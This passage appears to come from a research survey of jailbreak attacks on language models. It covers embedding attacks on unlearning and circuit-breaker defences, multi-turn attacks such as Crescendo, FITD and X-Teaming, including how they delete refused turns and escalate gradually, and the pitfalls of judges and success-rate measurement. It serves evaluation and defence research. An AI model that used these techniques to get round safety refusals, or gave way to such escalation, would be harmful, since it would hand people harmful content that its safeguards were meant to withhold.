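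The original Llama 2 answered 34.5 per cent of the questions correctly and the unlearned model 3.6 per cent. The best attack raised the unlearned model's score to 30.9 per cent, or 17 questions out of 55. That score again counts a question as answered if the attack succeeded at any point, this time over 100 iterations. It also includes answers read from the model's middle layers, which the program obtains by treating a layer's internal state as the final layer's. With the final layer alone, the best result was 25.5 per cent.

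More vectors made the attack worse. Individual attacks that read all layers recovered 25.5 per cent of the answers with one vector and 20 per cent with 20 vectors. Universal attacks did better than individual ones at every number of vectors tested. Both results suggest overfitting, in which vectors with more freedom can produce the opening in ways that don't help the model to answer. An evaluator looking for hidden knowledge should start with one vector shared across all the questions.

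The attack's 30.9 per cent is only about two questions better than repeated sampling without an attack. When the researchers asked the unlearned model each question 100 times at a high temperature, it gave the right answer at least once for 27.8 per cent of them. The attack was more reliable per attempt, at 9.7 per cent compared with 3.6, and combining it with repeated sampling reached 38.2 per cent. But repeated sampling alone shows that much of the knowledge had survived unlearning.

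Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) raise a deeper objection in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They counted how many optimised vectors it took to make a model produce the complete answer. On a dataset about invented writers, the average was about three for a model trained on the data, for seven versions of that model made to unlearn it, and for the original model, which had never seen it. An auditor could not have told these models apart by this count. A single vector could even make a model print 150 random characters.

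A string of 150 characters drawn at random from a set of 94 contains about 983 bits of information. An embedding of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has room for 65,536 bits, so a single vector can encode the whole string. Twenty tokens from Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 can encode at most about 300 bits, so with deterministic decoding, most such strings have no 20-token suffix that produces them.

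The objection applies fully only when the target contains the answer. Schwinn and colleagues' targets did not contain it, so the optimisation had no answer to encode in the vectors. Their test would still be stronger with a control model that never learned the material, such as the one Chen and colleagues used. If the attack draws as many correct answers from the control as from the model being tested, the answers come from guessing or from the attack itself.

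### Whether the threat is realistic

Anyone who can feed vectors into a model has its weights and could retrain it to comply. Arguably, then, a successful embedding attack shows nothing new about the danger of releasing the weights, and it is irrelevant to a hosted service that accepts only text. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) likewise calls the attack "unrealistically strong" for judging proprietary models.

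One reason to attack embeddings instead of retraining the model is that the attack needs fewer resources. Schwinn and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 for 50 iterations on 100 harmful conversations, after which it complied with 88.8 per cent of 390 AdvBench requests. A universal embedding attack reached the same rate after 30 iterations and 93.6 per cent after 90. The researchers report that the attack used "significantly less memory (25%)", which probably means a quarter of the memory but could mean a quarter less. The attack also needs no examples of harmful replies and leaves the weights unchanged.

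This comparison somewhat favours the attack, whose 130 training requests came from the same benchmark as the test, while the fine-tuning data came from elsewhere. An iteration of fine-tuning also involves a different amount of work from an iteration of the attack. Attackers can also disable refusals by editing the model's weights or activations. Two such methods averaged 91.3 and 93.7 per cent in Dubey and colleagues' tests, more than the optimised vectors. The better of the two needs long preparation, but then takes about as long per request as adding random noise. An embedding attack might therefore save time for a few requests, but editing the model once would work as well for thousands. Prefilling is simpler still and broke most open models in earlier tests. The objection is therefore largely right about how much danger embedding attacks add.

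This objection is much weaker when the attack is used as a worst-case audit. A claim that a defence removes a harmful ability, or makes it unreachable, covers every input, including inputs nobody can type. Circuit breakers are the best example. Their original evaluation reported success rates of 15.7 and 9.6 per cent for embedding attacks on two models. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* raised both rates to 100 per cent with three simple modifications, including changing the optimiser and generating several replies per attack, which showed that the first audit had missed a harmful ability that was still there. Embedding attacks also take little compute, which makes them useful for producing training examples.

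If an attack breaks every model, it can't show which defence is stronger, so an audit that compares defences needs an adjustable restriction on the attack, such as a limit on the share of embedding dimensions it can change. A low success rate may be due to a poorly tuned attack rather than a strong defence. The original circuit-breaker attack, for example, was very sensitive to its learning rate. The evaluator should therefore vary the optimiser settings, sample several replies and try random noise before concluding that the defence works.

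## Attacking over several turns of conversation

In a multi-turn attack, the attacker spreads the request over a conversation and uses the model's replies as context for the next message. Most of these attacks require only a chat window, unlike embedding attacks, which need the model's weights.

### Turns, calls and retries

If $q_t$ is the attacker's message in turn $t$ and $r_t$ is the reply, the model draws each reply from

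$$r_t \sim P(\cdot \mid q_1, r_1, \dots, q_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, q_t).$$

An attacker can request something without naming it by referring to the model's earlier answer. For example, if a user says "Name a fruit" and then "Where does it grow?", the second question is about apples or mangoes depending on which the model named.

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, tested how much the earlier turns contribute. They used a three-message conversation that gets Llama 2 70B to write a paragraph containing a swear word, and compared the probability that the reply begins with "Sure" with the probability that it begins with "I", which usually opens a refusal. The last message had a 99.9 per cent probability of success after both earlier turns, but only 17.3 per cent without the first. When the last message mentioned the word directly instead of referring back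 to it, the probability fell below 1 per cent, even after both earlier turns. This is a single mild example, and a compliant opening is not a full answer, but it shows that context can change the response to an identical message.

PAIR refines its prompt outside the conversation with the target, and *Chain of Attack* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) classifies it as a single-turn attack with feedback.

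Multi-turn attacks often refine their messages too, and this makes turns a poor measure of effort. After a refusal, the attacker can delete the last exchange and try another wording, using the edit button in some chat interfaces or by changing the list of messages sent to a hosted model. An invented run might look like this:

| Call to the target | Message | Reply | Turns kept |
|---|---|---|---|
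| 1 | Opening question | Answer | 1 |
| 2 | Follow-up | Refusal | 1 |
| 3 | Follow-up, reworded | Refusal | 1 |
| 4 | Follow-up, reworded again | Answer | 2 |
| 5 | Final request | Answer | 3 |

The finished conversation has three turns and no refusals, but the target received five calls.

### How five attacks run a conversation

The best-known automatic attacks all use a second language model to write the messages. They differ in how much planning they involve and in how they handle resistance from the target.

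| Attack | Plan | Messages | After a refusal or a weak reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | Fixed instructions with examples | One at a time, based on the latest reply | Deletes the message and writes another |
| ActorAttack | Several routes, each built around a person or thing linked to the topic | Drafted in advance | Softens the message or tries another route |
| Chain of Attack | Several candidate sequences, from which it selects one | Drafted in advance, then revised | Rewrites the message or goes back a turn |
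| FITD | Requests that escalate in small steps | Drafted in advance | Adds an intermediate step or asks the model to revise its last reply |
| X-Teaming | Several strategies, each with a persona, a context and a plan for the turns | One at a time, based on the plan and the conversation | Rewrites the message, and later changes strategy |

Crescendo, an attack by Russinovich and colleagues, begins with a harmless question about the topic and moves gradually towards the harmful request. When the target refuses, the program running the attack removes the exchange from the target's history but keeps it in the attacker model's record, so that model can avoid repeating the failed wording.

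*LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced ActorAttack, which they now call ActorBreaker. The attacker model first drafts the whole conversation, including the target's replies, on the assumption that the real target will answer similarly. On HarmBench, these prepared messages succeeded on an average of 72.7 per cent of requests across five models. Adjusting them to the target's actual replies raised the average to 81.2 per cent.

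Feedback made a larger difference in Chain of Attack. On 50 requests, the prepared sequence alone succeeded 42 per cent of the time on Vicuna-13B and 28 per cent on GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 96 and 68 per cent when the program could revise it. Part of the gain probably comes from the extra attempts that revision allows. The quality of the drafts probably also matters, because Yang and colleagues wrote theirs with Vicuna-13B, while Ren's team used GPT-4o.

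Chain of Attack bases each step on how close the latest reply is in meaning to the harmful request. It also sends the current message without the earlier conversation, to test whether that context helps. Suppose the previous reply scored 0.50 (all scores here are invented). If the new reply scores 0.60 with the conversation and 0.45 without it, the attack moves on to the next turn. If it scores 0.40 with the conversation and 0.60 without it, the conversation is lowering the score, so the attack goes back a turn. In most other cases, it rewrites the current message.

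FITD, introduced in *Foot-In-The-Door* (2025), is named after the sales technique of securing a small agreement before asking for a larger one. When the model refuses a request, the program checks whether the model's previous reply did what the previous message asked. If it did, the refused request was probably too large a step, so the program inserts a smaller one. If it didn't, the program asks the model to revise that reply to match the message.

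*X-Teaming* (2025) uses separate models to plan the attack, write the messages and score the replies from 1 to 5. The attack advances only when a reply beats the best score so far. Otherwise it uses TextGrad, in which a language model criticizes the message and then rewrites it to address the criticism. Despite its name, TextGrad computes no numerical gradient through the target. According to *ATTCK-R* (2026), a paper on a later attack, X-Teaming defaults to seven turns and up to four rewrites per turn.

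### The five attacks under common limits

The original papers used different turn limits, retry rules and judges, so their success rates aren't comparable. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, rebuilt all five attacks in one framework and ran them on the same 159 HarmBench requests. Qwen-2.5-32B wrote the messages and GPT-4o judged the replies. The framework splits each attack into five interchangeable components:

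- the strategy that guides the conversation;
- prompt generation, which writes the messages;
- refinement, which rewrites a failed message;
- flow control, which decides whether to continue, retry, restart or stop;
- the evaluation function, which judges the replies.

The researchers tested two budgets, each with at most five turns. The larger allows 50 calls to the target and restarts similar to those in the original papers, such as five routes for ActorAttack and ten strategies for X-Teaming. The smaller allows ten calls, at most three retries per turn and no restarts.

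They also measured success in two ways. The first uses the attack's own judge. The second requires three judges to agree: the yes-or-no judges from Chain of Attack and FITD, and a stricter one that scores replies from 1 to 5. The results for GPT-4o, in per cent, are as follows.

| Attack | Own judge, 50 calls | Own judge, 10 calls | All three judges, 50 calls | All three judges, 10 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
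| Crescendo | 74.2 | 79.3 | 64.8 | 67.3 |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5 | 80.5 | 49.1 | 44.7 |
| ActorAttack | 64.8 | 30.8 | 43.4 | 19.5 |
| FITD | 86.8 | 79.3 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| X-Teaming | 87.9 | 71.7 | 72.6 | 59.8 |

Crescendo ranks fourth in the first column and first in the last. ActorAttack loses the most from the smaller budget because it depends on switching routes. Crescendo's score rises by five points, or about eight requests, with the smaller budget. Fewer calls should not help, so this rise is probably due to chance, and other differences of that size may be too.

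FITD's success rate depends even more on the judge than on the budget, falling by 69 points when all three judges must agree. Part of this loss may come from stopping too early. An attack that ends as soon as its own lenient judge reports success has no further turns in which to meet the stricter judges' criteria. Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming have an advantage here because their own judge in this study is already the strict one.

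With the smaller budget and all three judges, the other targets gave these success rates:

| Attack | GPT-5 | Llama-3-70B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 18.3 | 63.5 | 45.9 |
| Chain of Attack | 11.3 | 40.3 | 34.6 |
| ActorAttack | 10.7 | 17.6 | 18.9 |
| FITD | 7.6 | 28.9 | 22.6 |
| X-Teaming | 25.2 | 59.1 | 39.0 |

Zhang's team next replaced one component of Crescendo at a time, with GPT-4o as the target and up to 20 calls. Using another attack's prompt generation lowered the success rate substantially. Replacing refinement or flow control had smaller effects, and some replacements raised the success rate. Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two strongest attacks, both write each message after seeing the previous reply, which may explain their lead, but the test doesn't isolate that feature. To make the components interchangeable, the team also limited ActorAttack to one route and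 X-Teaming to one strategy, which removed much of those attacks' ability to recover from a bad start.

*SoK* (the August 2026 review of multi-turn attacks, not the one that sorts jailbreaks into seven types) tests adaptation more directly. It compared three versions of X-Teaming, each with seven turns and the same number of retries. On GPT-4o, a version with a single fixed plan succeeded on 54 per cent of requests. A version that chose among several plans by their scores reached 64 per cent, and one in which a language model reasoned about the whole conversation reached 82 per cent. The order was the same on three other models. The fixed version had only one plan, however, so some of its disadvantage may come from having fewer options.

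Multi-turn attacks may not need a pool of named strategies. When Zhang and colleagues ran Crescendo's generator repeatedly at a high temperature, it eventually succeeded on about as many requests as X-Teaming's generator did with a different strategy each time, and it needed fewer runs. They then built CrescendoX, which combines Crescendo's prompt generation with X-Teaming's refinement and flow control. Judged by the strict scorer alone, CrescendoX beat both source attacks on 19 of 21 models. On GPT-5 its success rate was 38.7 per cent, compared with 25.2 for Crescendo and 32.7 for X-Teaming. The exceptions were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on which Crescendo did best, with 30.8 and 21.4 per cent. All these models are older than the current flagships.

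### Whether the turns themselves help

*AutoAdv* (2025) reports a success rate of 86 per cent with five turns and 35 per cent with one. But five turns also give the attacker five chances. If each message had an independent 35 per cent chance of success, at least one of five would succeed with probability $1 - 0.65^5$, or 88 per cent. Real requests differ in difficulty, so retrying would help less than this calculation suggests. Even so, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from conversation rather than from repeated attempts.

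Other large gaps between single-turn and multi-turn success rates have similar problems. *M2S* (2025) cites human multi-turn attacks that succeeded on over 70 per cent of HarmBench requests, while automated single-turn attacks on the same defences succeeded on below 10 per cent. That comparison changes both the attacker and the number of turns. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) found that 54.2 per cent of Crescendo attacks on a model with circuit breakers counted as successful, while an earlier study had reported an average of 3.8 per cent for single-turn attacks. Each Crescendo attack could use up to ten turns and ten deletions, and the paper reports that the automatic scorer did not always match its definition of success.

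*MultiBreak* (2026) finds that multi-turn prompts succeed more often than single-turn prompts with the same harmful intent, even with only one attempt per prompt, and that the gap grows with the number of turns. However, it groups its multi-turn prompts by how many turns a successful jailbreak took, so it may include only multi-turn prompts that had already worked.

*SoK* has the closest thing to an equal-retry test. It compared a plain request, up to ten lightly reworded retries, and FITD with a limit of ten turns on 100 requests from JailbreakBench. GPT-4o judged all the replies. The figures are percentages.

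| Method | Llama-3 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 34 | 43 | 12 | 5 |
| Reworded retries | 37 | 45 | 18 | 9 |
| FITD | 96 | 82 | 71 | 44 |

Ten retries added at most six points, while FITD added at least 39. This is good evidence that FITD does more than repeat the request, but the retries were a weak baseline. They apparently stayed in one conversation, with the model's earlier refusals still in context, and they changed the wording only slightly. A fairer test would use fresh conversations and a strong single-turn attack. The size of FITD's lead may also depend on the judge, given how much FITD's score changed in *MT-JailBench*.

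A second experiment in the same review keeps the number of turns constant and varies the choice and order of the questions before the request. Each of 50 target requests came after a series of related questions with harmfulness grades from an existing dataset. The table again gives success rates in per cent.

| Earlier questions | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-13B | Mistral | ChatGLM | Qwen2 | Llama-3 | Gemma-2-9B |
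|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly harmful | 96 | 100 | 100 | 74 | 100 | 82 | 72 |
| Mild throughout | 96 | 100 | 90 | 66 | 96 | 46 | 48 |
| Mixed order | 24 | 28 | 100 | 60 | 94 | 48 | 66 |

On Llama-3, gradual escalation beat mild questions by 36 points, so a long conversation alone was not enough. On the two Vicuna models, mild questions worked as well as gradual escalation, but a mixed order ruined the attack. So the choice and order of the earlier questions matter on some models, although this experiment has no single-turn control.

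Results from a different setting point the other way. *APort Vault* (2026) tests whether an attacker can make an AI agent carry out an unauthorised payment. At its middle difficulty levels, 10 of about 38,200 single-turn attempts succeeded, compared with 130 of about 36,400 multi-turn attempts. But 112 of those 130 successes came from one category, forged receipts. The other six categories together had 9 single-turn successes and 18 multi-turn successes. An overall success rate can therefore suggest that conversation helps attackers in general when most of the gain comes from one kind of attack.

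Single-turn attacks can also match multi-turn ones. In tests by Ren and colleagues on six models, the choice of attack affected the success rate more than the number of turns did. Two single-turn attacks that disguise the request, ReNeLLM and CodeAttack, had average success rates of 50.8 and 48.5 per cent. Among the multi-turn attacks, Chain of Attack averaged 19.3 per cent, Crescendo 49.3 and ActorAttack 77.7.

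The evidence supports the claim that context affects some models, but it doesn't establish by how much. None of these comparisons gives a strong single-turn attack the same number of calls as the multi-turn attack, in fresh conversations and with the same judge.

### Why these attacks all work on text

Nearly all multi-turn attacks are discrete, including the two in the *AdversariaLLM* toolbox. *SoK* lists 45 multi-turn methods, and its table identifies none as optimising embeddings or following gradients through the target. The messages come from templates, language models or people. Some methods use gradients to train the model that writes the messages, but the target still receives ordinary text. *TROJail* (2025), for example, trains its attacker on whole conversations and rewards useful intermediate steps.

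One obstacle is that changing an early message also changes the replies that follow. Suppose the attacker wants to improve the first of two messages and leaves $q_2$ fixed. If $R(r_2)$ is the judge's score for the last reply, the gradient of the expected score is

$$\nabla_{q_1} \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[R(r_2)\bigl(\nabla_{q_1} \log P(r_1 \mid q_1) + \nabla_{q_1} \log P(r_2 \mid q_1, r_1, q_2)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

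The first term accounts for how $q_1$ changes the first reply, and the second for its direct effect on the last reply. Ordinary gradients can't pass through the sampled reply $r_1$. A program that keeps $r_1$ fixed therefore omits the first term, and its solution may fail once the new $q_1$ produces a different reply. A program could instead estimate both terms by sampling, as REINFORCE does for single-turn attacks. But each additional turn adds another random reply, which makes the estimate noisier and requires more sampled conversations.

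The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of turns. Suppose each message has 50 tokens and each reply 300. To test a new first message in a five-turn conversation, the program must generate four replies before it can score a 20-token target after the fifth message. It therefore processes 1,470 tokens per candidate, compared with 120 for a single-turn prompt of 100 tokens and the same target. With GCG's 512 candidates, one step would process about 750,000 tokens. About 614,000 of these are in the replies, which the model has to generate one token at a time.

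An attacker with access to the model's weights can avoid these problems by keeping the earlier turns fixed and optimising only the last message. GCG and embedding attacks then work as usual, but the earlier turns serve only as a long prompt. More elaborate methods may also be in little demand, since single-turn embedding attacks already break many open models.

### What a multi-turn result has to state

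*EvalSafetyGap* calls for evaluators to fix attempt budgets in advance. One number is not enough for a conversation, because the attacker can use attempts in several ways.

| Detail to report | How it can change the result |
|---|---|
| Turn limit | ActorAttack's success on GPT-4o rose from 51.0 to 84.5 per cent when Ren and colleagues raised the limit from two turns to five |
| Retries per turn, and whether refusals stay in the conversation | Deleted refusals leave no trace in the finished transcript |
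| Restarts, and what changes between them | A restart may use a new strategy or just a new random sample |
| All calls to the target | Chain of Attack's comparison without context adds calls that are not part of the conversation |
| Stopping rule | Stopping at the first reply that a judge accepts gives a lenient judge several chances to make a mistake |
| Average run or best run | Crescendo succeeded in 56.2 per cent of runs on GPT-4, but on 98.0 per cent of requests in at least one of ten runs |

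The stopping rule should specify which judge is used and whether it sees only the latest reply or the whole conversation, because a harmful answer may be spread over several replies, none of which would count as a success by itself.

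## Measuring success and cost

The stopping rule and the judge matter just as much for single-turn attacks, and so do the test requests and the number of replies. Suppose an evaluator has $M$ requests and collects the replies $r_{i1}, r_{i2}, \dots$ to request $i$. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* defines the attack success rate as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\Bigl[\max_k h(r_{ik}) > \tau\Bigr],$$

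where $h$ is the judge's score for a reply, $\tau$ is the threshold for calling it harmful, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If three replies to a request score 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 and the threshold is 0.5, the attack succeeded on that request. An evaluator who collected only the first reply would record a failure.

### The test requests

AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues built to test GCG, has two parts. The first contains 500 harmful strings, 3 to 44 tokens long, and an attack succeeds only if the model outputs the exact string. The second contains 500 harmful requests, and any reasonable attempt to comply counts as a success. In most later papers, "AdvBench" refers to the requests, and the version used seems to have 520. Li and colleagues, for example, optimised universal suffixes on the first 10 and tested them on "the rest 510".

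Two studies that report HarmBench figures may have used quite different requests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of judges, gives the benchmark's test set as 400 requests, while *AdversariaLLM* lists 520. Few studies use them all. Boreiko and colleagues used 300, leaving out requests about copyright because these need a different kind of judging. Geisler and colleagues used the 200 standard requests, Hughes and colleagues used 159, and *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks* used the first 100.

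JailbreakBench has 100 requests, and StrongREJECT has 313 in its full version and 60 in its small one, according to *AdversariaLLM*. StrongREJECT and HarmBench are also the names of judges, so a paper that "uses StrongREJECT" may have used the requests, the judge or both.

The number of requests limits the precision of the measured success rate. If an attack's true success rate is $p$ and the $M$ requests are a random sample, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/M}$. At a true rate of 50 per cent, the measured rate will usually fall within about 13 points of the truth with 60 requests, 10 points with 100 and 6 points with 300. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 benchmark papers, of which only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

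Datasets can also contain mistakes. In one HarmBench entry, the request is for help with one kind of fraud, but the target string refers to another. If a token-forcing attack makes the model output this string, the model has answered the wrong request.

### The judge

The simplest judge counts any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success. As the tests of embedding attacks showed, it misclassifies both useless replies and harmful ones that include a warning. Longer lists cause other errors. The list that Boreiko and colleagues used to decide when to stop a search includes "Hello!" and "OpenAI", so a reply that opens with "Hello!" counts as a refusal.

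Most recent studies use a language model as the judge instead. Some developers fine-tune a model on labelled replies, while others prompt a general model with written instructions. JudgeZoo, a package released with *AdversariaLLM*, contains eight fine-tuned judges, four prompted ones and a filter for false positives. It warns users if their settings differ from those in the paper that introduced the judge.

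Judges also apply different standards. HarmBench's instructions exclude vague or very short answers but accept harmful code with errors. JailbreakBench's prompt requires specific details. Human labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* used a five-point scale on which partial compliance with significant caveats counts as harmful, and they ignored whether the content was correct. Two judges can therefore disagree about a reply while each follows its own rules correctly.

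To compare judges with people, Boreiko and colleagues labelled 2,000 replies from four models under five attacks. Two of the researchers marked each reply without knowing which model or attack had produced it, and counted it as a jailbreak only if it was harmful and relevant to the request.

| Judge | Accuracy (%) | Harmless replies flagged (%) | Harmful replies missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned for HarmBench | 92 | 4 | 18 |
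| Llama 3 70B, the researchers' own prompt | 91 | 10 | 6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91 | 8 | 14 |
| Llama Guard 2 8B | 89 | 10 | 13 |
| Llama 3 70B, JailbreakBench prompt | 84 | 3 | 42 |
| Llama Guard 7B | 77 | 8 | 52 |

The same Llama 3 judge missed 42 per cent of harmful replies with one prompt and 6 per cent with another. Boreiko and colleagues think the model often lacks information about which kinds of content count as harmful, so their prompt lists those kinds.

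These error rates distort an ASR in a way that depends on the true rate. If a judge flags a share $f$ of harmless replies and misses a share $m$ of harmful ones, a true rate $p$ becomes a measured rate of $p(1-m) + (1-p)f$. With one reply per request, the judges above would give these results (in per cent):

| True rate | HarmBench judge | Llama 3, JailbreakBench prompt | Llama 3, researchers' prompt |
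|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 11.7 |
| 20 | 19.6 | 14.0 | 26.8 |
| 60 | 50.8 | 36.0 | 60.4 |

The HarmBench judge overestimates the success rate of weak attacks and underestimates that of strong ones. When the true success rate is 2 per cent, about 70 per cent of the successes it reports are false. This matters most for well-defended models, where few attacks succeed. The 70 per cent figure assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same for new attacks and models, which may not be true.

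### Judges under attack

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tests that assumption with 6,642 human labels. The labelled replies came from four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, which were given plain requests and attacked with GCG, its REINFORCE version, Best-of-N and PAIR. The researchers compared the labels with the verdicts of four fine-tuned judges, including HarmBench's. On average, the judges did "only slightly better than a random coin-flip". The researchers attribute this to three differences from the data on which developers usually test judges: attacks can distort the model's language, each model has its own style, and some topics are harder to judge than others. For example, subtle propaganda may be harder to recognise than explicit violence.

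The two studies selected their replies differently, so this result need not contradict the 92 per cent accuracy above. The audit's labellers saw only replies that a fifth judge, the fine-tuned StrongREJECT model, had scored above 0.5. That removed the plain refusals, which are easy to classify and make up most of an ordinary sample. For its comparison of attacks and models, the audit also balanced the harmful and harmless replies. A judge that agreed with StrongREJECT on every reply would score exactly 50 per cent on such a set, however well it recognised refusals. The audit is therefore strong evidence that judges can't reliably check one another's positive verdicts, but not that their verdicts on all replies are random.

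An ASR counts the replies that a judge flags as harmful, so the judge's *precision*, the share of flagged replies that really are harmful, matters more than its accuracy. The audit suggests multiplying the reported ASR by the precision. For example, an ASR of 40 per cent with a precision of 59 per cent becomes about 24 per cent. This corrects for false positives but not for harmful replies that the judge missed.

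StrongREJECT's precision is uncertain. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, two people checked 400 flagged replies and found a precision of 59 per cent for greedy replies and 54 per cent for requests where the judge had flagged only one of many sampled replies. A larger audit lists 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless replies but gives their shares as 78 and 22 per cent, the reverse of what the counts imply. The precision in that sample was therefore either 22 or 78 per cent, depending on whether the researchers swapped the percentages or the counts.

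Some attacks gain more from judging errors than others. The audit found that Best-of-N, which samples thousands of replies, benefited disproportionately from false positives. REINFORCE-GCG optimises a judge's score, so it can exploit that judge's errors. Using a different judge for the final score reduces this problem, but the two judges may share a weakness.

The audit recommends requiring several flagged replies per request. It also introduces ReliableBench, a set of requests whose replies are easier to judge, and JudgeStressTest, a set of replies that judges misclassify. Restricting a test to ReliableBench should make the ASR more trustworthy, but the test then covers fewer kinds of harm.

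### How many replies, and from which prompt

Many papers measure success on one *greedy* reply, in which the model always picks its most likely next token. Users of hosted models usually get *sampled* replies, in which the model draws each token at random from its probabilities. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* found an average success rate of 16.4 per cent for single greedy replies and 14.1 per cent for single sampled ones, a difference that may be due to chance ($p = 0.063$).

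The number of replies makes a much larger difference. The study ran existing attacks on 100 HarmBench requests and sampled up to 50 replies at a temperature of 0.7, with StrongREJECT as the judge. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

| Model | GCG, 1 reply | GCG, 50 replies | AutoDAN, 1 reply | AutoDAN, 50 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25 | 73 | 61 | 96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 65 | 71 | 96 |
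| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 3 | 12 | 1 | 8 |
| Llama 2 7B trained to recover from harmful openings | 6 | 37 | 1 | 4 |

Gemma resists GCG better than Llama 3.1 when the evaluator samples one reply, but worse when the evaluator samples 50. Gemma more often gives a rare harmful answer among many refusals. The effect is stronger for the last model, on which GCG seems to fail almost completely until the evaluator samples more than one reply.

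Some of these successes are probably judging errors, but probably not most. If a judge flagged 4 per cent of harmless replies at random, 50 harmless replies would include at least one false alarm 87 per cent of the time. But BEAST's measured success rate on the circuit-breaker model was only 3 per cent with 50 replies, so false alarms must be concentrated in certain kinds of reply, and plain refusals must rarely cause them.

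The study also corrected its figures for the judge's precision. If each flagged reply has a 54 per cent chance of being genuine, the chance that at least one of three flagged replies to a request is genuine is $1 - 0.46^3$, or 90 per cent. This correction lowered GCG's rate on Llama 3.1 from 32 to 25 per cent for one reply and from 65 to 62 per cent for 50. The formula assumes that errors are independent, but the judge may make the same error on several replies to the same prompt, so the true correction for 50 replies could be larger.

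An attack's ASR over many replies is meaningful only when compared with a baseline of unmodified requests, each sampled the same number of times. At a temperature of 1, Llama 3.1 complied with 12 per cent of unmodified requests when asked once and 71 per cent when asked 1,000 times.

Evaluators also choose which of an attack's prompts to test. GCG's usual evaluation takes one reply to the final prompt, AutoDAN checks a reply every fifth step, and PAIR checks one for every draft. A cumulative ASR can't fall as the search continues, and extra attempts can raise it even if the prompts don't improve. To separate the effect of extra attempts from that of better prompts, the study compared 50 replies to the prompt from each step with 50 replies to the first prompt. Only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, consistently produced better prompts. On most models, GCG made refusals rarer without making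 the remaining replies more harmful.

Even greedy decoding isn't perfectly reproducible. Programs usually generate replies to several prompts in a batch, which can introduce small numerical differences that change a token and everything after it. *AdversariaLLM* compared batched replies with replies generated one at a time on Llama 3.1 8B. The standard software produced the same 256-token reply 19 per cent of the time, and the paper's own toolbox did so 71 per cent of the time.

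### One attack, three success rates

Papers report that GCG succeeds against Llama-2-7B-Chat 88, 56 or 36 per cent of the time, and each figure is correct for the test that produced it.

| ASR (%) | Task | Requests | Judge | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | One suffix for 25 requests, tested on the same 25 | AdvBench | Any reasonable attempt to comply, with human judgement where needed | 500 steps of 512 candidates, shared |
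| 56 | A separate suffix for each request | First 100 from AdvBench | Same | 500 steps of 512 candidates each |
| 36 | A separate suffix for each request | 300 from HarmBench | HarmBench's fine-tuned Llama 2 13B | Up to 500 steps of 512 candidates each |

The first two come from Zou and colleagues. Their 88 per cent is only 22 of 25 requests, so the 84 per cent that the same suffix reached on new requests is the better figure for a universal attack. The shared search runs each candidate on up to 25 requests, so it needs at most about as many forward passes per request as a separate search. A larger budget per request therefore doesn't explain the higher figure.

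The confusion began in the original paper, whose summary of results gives 88 per cent for harmful behaviours on Llama 2 without mentioning the shared suffix. The paper also reports 88 per cent for exact strings on Vicuna, but that is a separate test. In 2026, *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* repeated the Llama 2 figure and added "with enough iterations", although both of Zou's experiments ran for 500 steps.

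The 36 per cent comes from Boreiko and colleagues, who changed several things at once. They used different requests, placed Llama 2's safety-oriented system prompt before each one, and used the HarmBench judge to assess replies of up to 512 tokens. They also stopped the search early once the loss fell to 0.05.

Li and colleagues also used the first 100 AdvBench requests and GCG's original settings, but with HarmBench's judge, and obtained a success rate of 44 per cent. The stricter judge may therefore explain much of the drop from 56 to 36. But with only 100 requests per run, the difference between 56 and 44 could also be due to chance. Hu and colleagues, moreover, reported 53.8 per cent for GCG on AdvBench with the same judge, in a test that stopped at the first success. The published results don't reliably show how much of the 20-point drop is due to the judge, the requests or the system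 prompt.

The relevant figure for how often GCG breaks a given request is 56 or 36 per cent, depending on which test is closer to the reader's own. The 88 per cent figure measures something else and shouldn't serve as a baseline for an attack that optimises each request separately.

### Queries, time and FLOPs

An ASR is also hard to interpret without knowing how much effort the attack took. *AdversariaLLM* records effort as queries, wall time and FLOPs. In the toolbox, a *query* is one forward pass through the model, whereas for a hosted service it usually means one message. Readers have to check which definition a paper uses, because a single message with a 500-token reply requires hundreds of forward passes.

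*Wall time*, or elapsed time, can vary widely even for one method. *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (2023) reports that 500 GCG steps took about 12 hours on two A100 graphics cards, compared with 85 minutes on a single card for Li and colleagues.

Researchers usually estimate FLOPs from the size of the model and the length of the text. A forward pass takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, roughly one multiplication and one addition. The usual estimate for the backward pass is 4, but that figure comes from training, which also computes gradients for the weights. An attack doesn't change the weights, so it can skip about half of the backward pass's computation, and 4 is probably too high.

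Take a model with 8 billion parameters and an input of 80 tokens, counting the request, suffix, template and target string.

| Operation | Calculation | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | 2 × 8 × 10⁹ × 80 | 1.28 × 10¹² |
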